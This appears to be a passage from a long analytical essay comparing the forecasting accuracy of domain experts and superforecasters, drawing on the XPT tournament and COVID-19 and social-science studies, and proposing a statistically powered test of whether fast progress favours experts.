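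Two results are thin evidence, and a single plant could have reversed the one on carbon capture. If one more plant had captured 500,000 tonnes in 2024, the total would have been 0.51 million tonnes. The experts would then have been closer, missing by 0.09 million tonnes against the superforecasters' 0.19 million. The tournament also asked about both technologies in 2030, which should help to show whether the experts were wrong or only early.

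The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did on all six of these results, four in AI and two in climate technology. If experts were equally likely to lean either way on each question, independently of the others, this would happen 1.6% of the time. But one group of experts answered the AI questions and another answered the climate questions, and people who lean one way on one question will probably lean the same way on the next. The evidence is therefore closer to two independent results than six, and two would both lean towards more change by chance 25% of the time.

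### How expecting change can pass for skill

Suppose some measure of progress stands at 10 in both AI and climate technology. A cautious forecaster predicts that any such measure will rise by half in two years, and an eager one predicts that it will triple. Neither forecaster knows anything about either field. Two years later, the AI measure has reached 40 and the climate measure 11.

| Forecaster | Forecast for both fields | Miss in AI | Miss in climate technology | Average miss |
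|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 15 | 25 | 4 | 14.5 |
| Eager | 30 | 10 | 19 | 14.5 |

The eager forecaster is much more accurate than the other on AI, much less accurate on climate technology and equally accurate overall. The XPT's experts compared with the superforecasters in much the same way. They were more accurate on AI, less accurate on climate technology and equally accurate across all subjects. Someone who understood both fields would have made a different forecast for each, perhaps 35 for AI and 12 for climate technology, and been more accurate than either of these two forecasters.

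The climate results therefore count against the idea that experts forecast better in general, since knowledge of hydrogen or carbon capture should have made their forecasts more accurate. Experts could still have an advantage in fast-moving fields, because the speed hypothesis is compatible with their doing worse where change is slow. But the eager forecaster in the table matches the experts' record without any knowledge of the field, so that record can't show whether experts know more or just expect more change.

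The pattern also depends on calling climate technology slow, though it did not look slow in 2022. Carbon capture was presumably no higher that year than the 2024 figure of 0.01 million tonnes, so even the superforecasters' median implied at least a 32-fold rise. If "fast" means a field that turned out to change a lot, people who habitually expect change will do better in fast fields almost by definition. The speed hypothesis is more interesting only if fields are classified by what people could observe before they forecast. By the participants' own expectations, carbon capture was about to become a very fast field, and the experts did worse there.

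### Experts can also expect too little

Experts sometimes expect too little change, as the XPT's AI experts did with AI and energy experts did with technology costs. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs*, an article from the European Union's research information service, describes a study that compared past forecasts from experts and statistical models with actual costs in 2019. Both underestimated how far costs would fall for almost all the technologies, but the models came closer than the experts.

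This doesn't rule out the rival explanation, which only requires experts to expect more change than generalists do. The energy study didn't include generalists, who might have been even more cautious. But experts don't always expect more change than generalists. On LEAP's question about AI-discovered drugs, the superforecasters expected more than the experts did, though most of those experts knew more about AI or policy than about drugs, so this isn't a clear counterexample.

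In one case from political science, experts seem to expect too much unwelcome change. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, surveys experts about threats to American democracy. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists the experts' median probabilities beside a second set, adjusted with what the group calls a "pessimism calibration". Enthusiasm can hardly explain excessive pessimism. People who study how democracies fail may find failure easier to imagine, much as AI researchers may find it easier to imagine a breakthrough.

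The group also publishes forecasts from Metaculus and several AI systems. For six events, readers can compare these with the experts' forecasts, but the dates differ. One AI system made its forecasts on 16 June, while the experts could answer until 27 July, so they could use almost six more weeks of news.

### COVID-19: experts against the public

Epidemics can move faster than AI. In a German survey from mid-March 2020, members of the public predicted the country's COVID-19 death toll by the end of the year, and the actual toll passed their median prediction in 16 days. If fast change favours experts, they should have forecast that pandemic well.

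*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) compared forecasts from 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public. Nearly everyone answered between 7 and 12 April 2020, and the questions were about the situation on 31 December. The researchers recruited the experts through social media and counted anyone in a relevant occupation as an expert. Most were statisticians, mathematical modellers or clinicians, and only 19 were epidemiologists.

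The fairest comparison is with the 524 laypeople who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test. The last column of the table shows how much lower the experts' pooled forecast scored than the numerate laypeople's on the continuous ranked probability score, where lower is better. This score extends the Brier score to numerical forecasts by comparing a whole probability distribution with the outcome.

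| Quantity at the end of 2020 | Experts' median | Numerate laypeople's median | Result | Experts' score lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 25,000 | 75,346 | 22% |
| UK infections | 4 million | 0.8 million | 6.4 million | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 30 | 11.8 | 83% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 30 | 4.55 | 72% |

The experts were more accurate than the public on all four questions. A general expectation of disaster can't explain this, because it would have raised all their forecasts. They gave higher figures than the public for deaths and infections but much lower ones for an infected person's risk of dying. They seem to have understood that the disease would spread widely and kill a small share of those who caught it. This is the best evidence from another field that experts know something useful, apart from any tendency to expect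 more change.

However, Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts may have done well on the fatality rates simply because they had seen early published estimates. The scores fit that suggestion, since the experts' lead was very large on the fatality rates but modest on deaths and infections, which depended on eight more months of government decisions and public behaviour. If access to published estimates explains most of the experts' lead, a good briefing could have given generalists much of the same advantage.

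The experts were also too confident. Each participant gave four ranges that they thought each had a 75% chance of containing the answer, so about three should have contained it. On average, 1.8 of the experts' ranges did, compared with 0.7 of the numerate laypeople's. The four questions also overlap, because the researchers estimated infections by dividing deaths by an estimated fatality rate.

Recchia and colleagues point out that a high score on a numeracy test does not make someone a superforecaster, and they do not conclude that experts would beat people with practice at forecasting. They cite a preliminary analysis by Metaculus in which its users appear to have outperformed disease modellers on several COVID-19 questions. Metaculus had an obvious interest in that result.

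### COVID-19: experts against practised forecasters

Thomas McAndrew and Nicholas Reich surveyed American disease experts twelve times early in the pandemic. Recchia and colleagues use some of the results to show that even specialists could badly underestimate fast growth. On 16 and 17 March 2020, 18 infectious disease modellers forecast how many cases the United States would have reported by 29 March. Their pooled forecast gave an 80% chance that the number would be between 10,500 and 81,500. The actual number was 139,061, and 15 of the 18 modellers had each given a highest figure below that.

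These people modelled epidemics for a living and were forecasting less than two weeks ahead, yet they still expected too little growth. The shortage of tests at the time may have made the true growth hard to see. Without generalists' answers to the same question, we can't tell whether their specialist knowledge helped.

A survey on 4 and 5 May allows a direct comparison between experts and Metaculus users, because both groups predicted how many Americans would die of COVID-19 by the end of 2020. McAndrew and Reich were by then also collecting forecasts from Metaculus, whose users include many practised forecasters but few superforecasters.

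| Group | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Disease experts | 256,000 | 118,000 to 1.2 million |
| Metaculus | 197,000 | 120,000 to 460,000 |
| Result | 379,705 | |

The experts' median was closer to the result. But if the ends of each range are the 10th and 90th percentiles, the scoring rule LEAP uses gives the experts a penalty of about 170,000 and Metaculus one of about 125,000, because the experts' range extended so far above the result. Scoring by ratios, so that a forecast of half the true number is as bad as one of double, puts the experts ahead by 7%. Since the winner depends on the scale, this one question is weak evidence about who forecasts better.

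The experts again expected more than the generalists, and the outcome was higher still. But in the 2014 Ebola outbreak, the outcome was lower than many experts had feared. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published forecasts in which only 37% came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Of seven predictions meant as best cases, four were still too high. Some of the forecasts may have turned out too high because they led governments to act and so prevented deaths.

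Experts who tend to predict large epidemics will look accurate in a pandemic but not in an outbreak that health workers contain. The same is true of a forecaster who expects fast change, who will look better on AI than on climate technology. Generalists' forecasts for Ebola would show whether the experts expected a larger outbreak than other people did. For COVID-19, the fatality rates suggest that the experts' advantage came from more than a tendency to predict large epidemics.

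Most other pandemic studies are less useful here because they compare human forecasters with epidemiological models, and they often group experts and non-experts together.

### Social trends that barely move

If the speed hypothesis is right, experts should have little advantage in a field that changes slowly. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) tested how well social scientists could forecast quantities such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias when given past data. The larger of its two tournaments drew 546 forecasts from 120 teams.

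On average, the social scientists did no better than simple statistical rules, such as extending a straight line or predicting the historical average. They also did no better than the pooled forecast of 802 members of the public. The second comparison is a little unfair to the scientists, because only the public's forecasts were pooled. Even so, their expertise gave them no visible advantage over the public.

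Among the scientists, those who had studied the topic they were forecasting were more accurate than the rest, as were those who used simpler models and relied on past data. Specialists who merely expected more change would have done worse on trends that barely moved. So knowledge of the topic probably helped, but not enough to make the average scientist more accurate than a straight-line forecast.

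That fits the speed hypothesis, though it also suits those who think method matters most.

### One million crowd forecasts

A much larger study covers twelve fields over ten years but doesn't separate experts from generalists. The psychologist Michael Gilead and his colleagues at Tel Aviv University analysed 1,014,122 forecasts, made from hours to years ahead, on Metaculus and three prediction markets, Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. They posted an early version as *The knowability of the future* and published the study in the journal PNAS in October 2026.

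The forecasts were well calibrated overall. They were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through the time a question was open, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a news report on the study. They then became more accurate as the event approached, mainly because the crowds got better at telling what would happen from what wouldn't.

Good average calibration can hide errors in particular fields. The published abstract, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes approvingly in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, mentions systematic over- and underestimation "in highly consequential areas". NEWSru.co.il reports that the crowds' probabilities were too high for events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for those involving elections. About 80% of the questions concerned sport and economics, Gilead told the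 Israeli newspaper Globes (*החוקר שבדק מיליון הימורים ומוכן להמר בעצמו על תוצאות הבחירות*), so the overall result is weak evidence of accuracy on technology questions.

In the same interview, Gilead discussed security questions, on which events priced at 75% happened only about 63% of the time. That error matters to someone planning for a war, but it adds only (0.75 − 0.63)² = 0.014 to the Brier score. Perfectly calibrated forecasts would have scored 0.233, so the bias makes the score about 6% worse.

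These biases don't follow the pace of change in any obvious way. Crowds' probabilities for technology were too high, whereas they should have been too low if crowds were slow to appreciate fast fields. Their probabilities were also too high for war and diplomacy, where little usually changes over a few months. Crowds may overrate dramatic events, but their probabilities for elections, which are also dramatic, were too low.

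The technology result does resemble the XPT's misses on hydrogen and carbon capture, and it agrees with the weak signs of such a bias in Metaculus's early AI forecasts. People who trade on technology questions may be the ones who expect the most from technology, which would produce this bias even without experts. Wishful thinking could also explain it. Gilead found that crowds were more accurate about war than about peace, and suspects that hoping for peace affected their judgment. Hope could also have made people too optimistic about clean energy, but it can't explain the pessimism of Bright Line Watch's experts.

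These results can be consistent with the finding that nearly everyone underestimated AI, because the two involve different kinds of question. Prediction markets usually ask whether something will happen by a deadline, while the best-known AI misses were about how high a benchmark score or a company's revenue would go. Someone can overestimate how many products will launch by December and still underestimate how capable they will be. Technology is also a much broader category than AI, so overestimates about other technologies could easily outweigh underestimates about AI.

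### Where experts met superforecasters on equal terms

Few of these studies compare experts with superforecasters. The British COVID-19 survey and the social science tournaments used members of the public instead, the American survey used Metaculus, and the PNAS study used whole crowds. The contest with intelligence analysts included superforecasters but mixed them with ordinary volunteers.

Outside forecasts of AI progress, that leaves two scored comparisons in which both groups answered the same questions in the same period: the XPT's pair of climate questions and the laboratory trial of novices with and without AI. In both, the superforecasters' medians were closer to the outcomes, and the experts had expected more to happen than did. But the virologists' error in forecasting the laboratory trial had more to do with how hard laboratory work is than with the pace of a technology.

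Experts also expected more change than superforecasters on the XPT's AI questions, and there their forecasts were more accurate. This could be because they tend to expect change and AI happened to change a lot, or because fast progress favours experts, since neither of the fields where they forecast worse turned out to be moving fast. The evidence doesn't include a fast-moving field other than AI where superforecasters and experts answered the same questions. COVID-19 could have provided one. Researchers began combining forecasts from Metaculus and Good Judgment with those of disease modellers, but when Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2021, nobody had systematically evaluated the results.

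## A test that could settle the question

To test whether fast progress favours experts, researchers would need to ask both experts and superforecasters questions from many fields, some fast-moving and some slow. Scores on AI questions alone can't settle this because AI is only one field.

For each field, let G be the experts' advantage in Brier score, which is positive when they are more accurate than the superforecasters. The test should estimate b in

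G = a + b × speed + u

Here a is the advantage experts would have in a field that wasn't changing at all. The last term, u, covers every other difference between fields, such as how good their experts are at forecasting or how much of their data is public. A large G for AI could come from any of the three terms. The hypothesis is right if b is above zero, whatever the value of a.

### Measuring speed in advance

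The organisers should record each field's rate of progress before anyone makes a forecast. The simplest measure is how fast an indicator, such as a cost or a benchmark score, has changed over the past few years.

Patents can be used to estimate how fast a technology improves when it has no good data series. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sorted 97% of American patents into technologies and estimated each technology's rate of improvement from how central its patents are in the citation network. The estimates run from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for one kind of network software. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) gives the method some support, reporting that predicted rates came close to the measured ones in 28 technologies.

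Growth may be the wrong measure of speed, though, because steady growth is easy to extrapolate. The organisers could instead measure how soon old data stop being a guide, by extending each indicator's trend from two years ago to today and checking how far it misses the actual value. An indicator that exactly doubles every year would score zero on this measure despite its fast growth.

The study could record both measures, but the organisers should name one as the main measure before any results come in. Otherwise they could pick whichever gave the answer they liked.

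### Why choosing the fast fields afterwards is circular

If the organisers called fields "fast" only after seeing which had changed most, the study would favour anyone who always expects a lot of change, and the organisers could mistake that habit for expertise.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows how badly this kind of selection can mislead. The paper simulated 10,000 outcomes that averaged zero and scored three forecasters. The first knew everything that anyone could know about each outcome in advance. The second always predicted zero. The third, the "extremist", always added 2.5 to the first forecaster's prediction.

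| Forecaster | Average miss, all outcomes | Average miss, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always zero | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest outcomes. Lerch and colleagues point out that after the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, the public similarly credited the economists who had predicted it with superior foresight.

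The XPT's four AI results carry some of the same risk. If each is scored as a yes-or-no question, the experts' Brier scores were on average 0.24 better than the superforecasters', a huge difference. But the Forecasting Research Institute highlighted those results after it knew the outcomes, and all four were surprises in the same direction. A new study is unlikely to find a gap anywhere near that large.

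*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by what people predicted rather than by what happened. The organisers could separate the questions on which the experts forecast more change than the superforecasters from those on which they forecast less. Experts who know more should score better on both sets. Experts who merely expect more change can score better on the first set when progress is fast, but that tendency would give them no advantage on the second.

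### Which fields, and which questions

The test needs fast fields, slow fields, and fields where people expected progress that hasn't come. The first two aren't enough on their own, because recent growth in them is usually a fair guide to what people expect. In the third, a habit of expecting change makes forecasts worse, but knowledge of the obstacles should improve them.

| Recent change | What people in the field expect | Possible subjects |
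|---|---|---|
| Fast | More fast change | AI benchmark scores, length of software tasks AI can complete |
| Slow | Little change | Crop yields, share of adults in the labour force |
| Slow | Fast change | Direct air capture, cost of green hydrogen |

The organisers can't know which fields will stall next, so they have to choose these from past data too. They could pick fields where companies' announced plans have far exceeded measured growth for several years. Some of those fields will then grow quickly, which is fine because a list of only future failures would be as biased as a list of only future booms.

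The fast group needs several fields other than AI. Genome sequencing, batteries, rocket launches and new epidemics are candidates, if their recent data qualify them. Without other fields, the study would only compare AI with everything else, and any feature unique to AI could explain the result.

The questions also have to be about equally hard in every field. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, warns that scores from different sets of events cannot be compared fairly when the events happen at different rates. Suppose experts give the true probability and superforecasters give half of it. The experts' expected Brier advantage is (0.40 − 0.20)² = 0.04 if the true probability is 40%, but only 0.0004 if it is 4%. A study that asked about uncertain events in AI and unlikely events in crop yields would therefore find that experts' advantage grows with the speed of progress, even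 if experts were equally well informed in both fields.

Comparing gaps instead of raw scores doesn't remove this problem. It would be better to fit a simple statistical trend to each indicator and set the thresholds where that trend gives a 25%, 50% or 75% chance. Every field would then have the same mix of deadlines and, as measured by the trend, the same mix of easy and hard questions.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that leading AI benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. Once the best score is 97%, forecasters have almost nothing left to disagree about, so questions on revenue, task length or newer benchmarks would be more useful.

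### Fair conditions for both groups

The intelligence community's tournament of 2011 to 2015 is a good model for this test. According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), the competing research teams built their own platforms but used the same questions, and the organisers fixed the scoring criteria in advance.

Experts and superforecasters should also get the same pay and spend about the same time on each question. In LEAP, the median superforecaster spent twice as long on a survey as the median expert, for half the basic pay. Both groups should be able to revise their forecasts, but only on set dates, because otherwise the group that logged in more often would score better for that reason alone.

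Prizes can distort forecasts. MacKay, who runs football prediction contests at the University of York, explains that someone in second place near the end has a reason to gamble on extreme probabilities, while the leader has a reason to play safe, as MacKay did when he was ahead in 2010. Paying everyone in proportion to their score avoids both problems. Witkowski et al. (2021) also designed contests in which honest forecasts remain the best strategy.

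The expert and superforecaster pools should be the same size. If individual forecasts scatter by 15 points around their group's average, that scatter adds 0.0045 to the Brier score of a pool of five and 0.0008 to that of a pool of 30. The larger pool therefore scores almost 0.004 better because of its size alone. When one group has more members, the organisers can repeatedly draw random samples from it that match the smaller group's size, then average the samples' scores.

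The test needs a separate rule for private information. Banning people who have seen unpublished results would exclude some of the knowledge that the hypothesis attributes to experts. Including them without noting their inside knowledge would make experts as a group look better informed than they are. The organisers could ask participants to mark the questions on which they have inside knowledge, then score the experts with and without those forecasts. Employees bound by secrecy would still have to skip some questions.

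A study that starts now also needs a rule on AI assistance. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that in July 2026, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary ForecastBench leaderboard that covers only questions drawn from datasets. If everyone copies the same AI system, experts and superforecasters will give the same answers, even if one group knows more. A ban would be impossible to enforce over several months. A more practical design would be to collect a first forecast under supervision, then give everyone the same AI system and collect a second.

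The test should also include AI systems as a separate group, and a simple trend extrapolation. The AI systems should forecast at the same time as the people, because tests on past questions can leak the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as a reason to doubt several claims that AI had matched superforecasters.

### Separating the causes

Even a clear relationship between the speed of AI progress and the experts' advantage wouldn't show what causes that advantage. Organisers can't randomly assign expertise, but they can randomly choose who gets a briefing or training. *Research summary prediction polling* describes how the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned its volunteers to experimental conditions, which let it measure the effects of training and teamwork.

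| Added group | Compare with | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters with a briefing from experts | Superforecasters without one | How much of the experts' advantage is easy to pass on |
| Experts with calibration training | Experts without it | How much accuracy experts lose by handling probabilities badly |
| Mixed teams | Equally large teams of only experts or only superforecasters | Whether knowledge and forecasting skill help more in combination |

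The briefing should contain facts and explanations but no forecasts, because superforecasters could match the experts by copying their probabilities. Some superforecasters could get only recent news, such as Minerva's 50.3% score on MATH. Others could also get technical reasoning, such as how much a better way of choosing among Minerva's attempts might raise that score. Comparing the two groups' forecasts would show how much of the experts' advantage comes from getting news early and how much from understanding the technology.

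Calibration training can be quick. The Good Judgment Project's tutorial took about an hour. Training experts this way would help answer a long-standing complaint that these comparisons set selected forecasters against unselected experts. The usual way to find top forecasters, according to Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), is to start with thousands of people, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the best 2%. Finding 20 experts that way would take 1,000 candidates in each field, and many fields don't have that many willing experts.

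A cheaper solution is to give all participants the same general questions, outside anyone's specialty. The analysis could then compare experts with superforecasters of similar general skill. The answers would also show whether AI experts are better forecasters in general than, say, agricultural scientists, a difference that would otherwise look like an effect of faster progress in AI.

### How many questions it would take

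Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two AI models on the same benchmark questions, and it works equally well for two groups of forecasters. The number of independent questions needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / gap²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. SD is the standard deviation, across questions, of the difference between the two groups' scores.

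If the gap worth detecting is 0.03 and the SD is 0.15, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0225 / 0.0009, or about 196 questions. A gap of 0.03 results when experts give the true probability and superforecasters miss it by about 17 percentage points.

Both inputs are assumptions, and the answer is sensitive to them. MacKay shows that luck in the outcomes can't add more to SD than the typical difference between the two forecasts. On the XPT's four AI results, the groups' probabilities typically differed by 16 points, so an SD of 0.15 is reasonable for questions like those. But the advantage may vary from question to question, which would make SD larger. Miller uses an SD of one third in an example about AI models and needs 969 questions to detect the same gap.

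*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) shows what a real study of this size can detect. It measured how deliberation changed AI systems' log scores on 202 questions. An improvement of 0.020 was statistically significant in one condition, where the standard deviation was 0.117 (p = 0.017), but an improvement of 0.022 was not significant in another, where the standard deviation was 0.237 (p = 0.182).

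A study needs more questions to tell two groups apart when they largely agree. If one group gives exactly the right probabilities and the other is off by d, the expected gap in Brier score is d² and its standard deviation is at most about d, so the study needs up to 7.85/d² questions. That is about 260 if the groups differ by 17 percentage points and 3,140 if they differ by 5. LEAP's experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to most questions, so a test on AI today might need thousands. But a 5-point error adds only 0.0025 to the expected Brier score, and few people who use forecasts would care about a gap that small.

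The test needs more questions if some of them are related, as when one new model can settle five benchmark questions at once. For groups of m questions whose score differences have a correlation of r, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 3, so the test would need about 590 questions instead of 196. The true factor could be higher. On one reading benchmark that Miller examined, the real margin of error was three times the figure calculated by treating the questions as independent, which would require nine times as many questions.

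The calculation so far covers the gap in a single field or group of fields. The hypothesis is about the difference between the gaps in fast and slow fields, and detecting a difference of 0.03 takes about four times as many questions. Splitting the questions between the two kinds of field doubles the variance of each gap, and subtracting one gap from the other doubles it again. The study would need about 2,350 questions if they come in groups of five, or 785 if every question is independent, so writing single questions on many separate topics is a better use of forecasters' time.

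The study would also need enough fields, because fields differ for reasons other than speed, and more questions about the same fields can't average those differences away. If those differences give G a standard deviation of 0.02 between fields, the study would need at least seven fast fields and seven slow ones, even with unlimited questions. With 20 of each, it would need about 1,200 independent questions, or 30 per field. Estimating the gap separately for fields where progress stalled would require additional fields and questions.

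The study would be large but possible. Suppose 20 people from each group answer each question. If 88 superforecasters took part, as many as answered the XPT's questions about AI risk, each would answer about 270 questions. This would take each of them around 75 hours over the length of the study, at the pace of LEAP's superforecasters. Each expert would answer only the 30 questions in their own field, which would take about eight hours, but the study would need 800 experts, more than twice as many as LEAP has. The briefed and trained groups would need more people or more hours.

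### What existing projects will supply

LEAP will run until 2028, and at five or six questions a month it will include around 200 questions. Detecting a gap of 0.03 takes 196, so that would be enough if the questions were independent and resolved soon. But many of them are related, and some won't resolve until 2040.

LEAP also covers only AI and its effects, so it can't be used to compare AI with other fields, but it could provide a smaller test within AI. Recent waves covered robotics, the economy, security and AI research, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, and these don't all change at the same rate. The same panellists answer every wave, which removes some of the differences between fields that would complicate a larger study. If experts' advantage grows with the speed of progress, it should be larger on software and mathematics benchmarks than on slower-moving subjects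 such as work and economic growth.

The XPT's next questions resolve in 2030 and are closer to the right design because they cover several kinds of field. The AI questions cover when a system will first pass the four tests, American spending on computer research, and the share of the economy that comes from software and information services. The climate questions cover global temperature, the share of electricity from solar and wind, and, for a second time, green hydrogen and direct air capture. Other questions cover labour force participation, nuclear weapons and epidemics.

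Some of these questions won't separate the groups. For example, both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so they will score about the same whatever happens. The question about the four tests is more likely to separate them. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120, while the AI experts' median was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2100. If a system passes the tests in 2030, that date will be within the experts' range but five years before the superforecasters' range begins.

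The best-known 2030 question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by that year that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance and the median AI expert 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' forecast by only about 1.1 to 1 (0.99 to 0.91).

The 9% comes from just five AI experts. The spread of their forecasts on this question tripled during the tournament, while the superforecasters' spread fell by 42%. The median among all the experts who answered, whatever their field, was 3%. The outcome also depends on Bostrom's choice of words. In a 2026 interview with the Swiss news site watson, *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années*, he said that existing systems already come close to the human level. A 1% chance now looks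 much too low, although he did not affirm that AGI exists.

The XPT has too few questions to settle the matter. With 38 independent questions and an SD of 0.15, a study can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.07 or more. The 2030 questions will help, but participants made those forecasts in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The results can show who forecast better then, but not whether experts who follow AI today have an advantage over superforecasters who also follow it.

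*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says the field has too few resolved forecasts and suggests that agencies such as the National Science Foundation could fund better evidence. It also says forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. That should rule out AI companies and firms that sell superforecasts as organisers of a contest between experts and superforecasters.

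### What each result would mean

The organisers should publish how they will interpret the possible results before they start. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.021. If experts' estimated advantage is at least 0.021 larger in fast fields than in slow ones, the data support a link with speed. If the estimated difference is below 0.009, the data rule out a difference as large as 0.03. Anything in between is inconclusive, and the organisers would need to add questions.

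| Result | What it would mean for the speed hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Experts' advantage grows with speed, including on questions where they forecast less change than superforecasters | Strong support |
| Their advantage grows with speed, but a short news briefing removes it | Support, but generalists can catch up cheaply |
| Experts lead in AI but not in other fast fields | Something particular to AI explains their lead |
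| Experts lead in fast fields, lose where progress stalled, and lead only where they forecast more change | Expecting change explains their lead better than knowledge does |
| Experts lead by the same amount at every speed | Refuted, although experts would still be the better forecasters |
| The difference between fast and slow fields is too small to matter | Refuted for practical purposes |
| Experts' advantage shrinks as speed rises | Refuted, and generalists' methods hold up better than their critics expect |

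If the simple trend is as accurate as both groups in the fast fields, a policymaker has little reason to pay for either, even if b is clearly positive. If experts' advantage rises with the measure of broken trends but not with the measure of growth, the hypothesis should refer to broken trends instead of speed.
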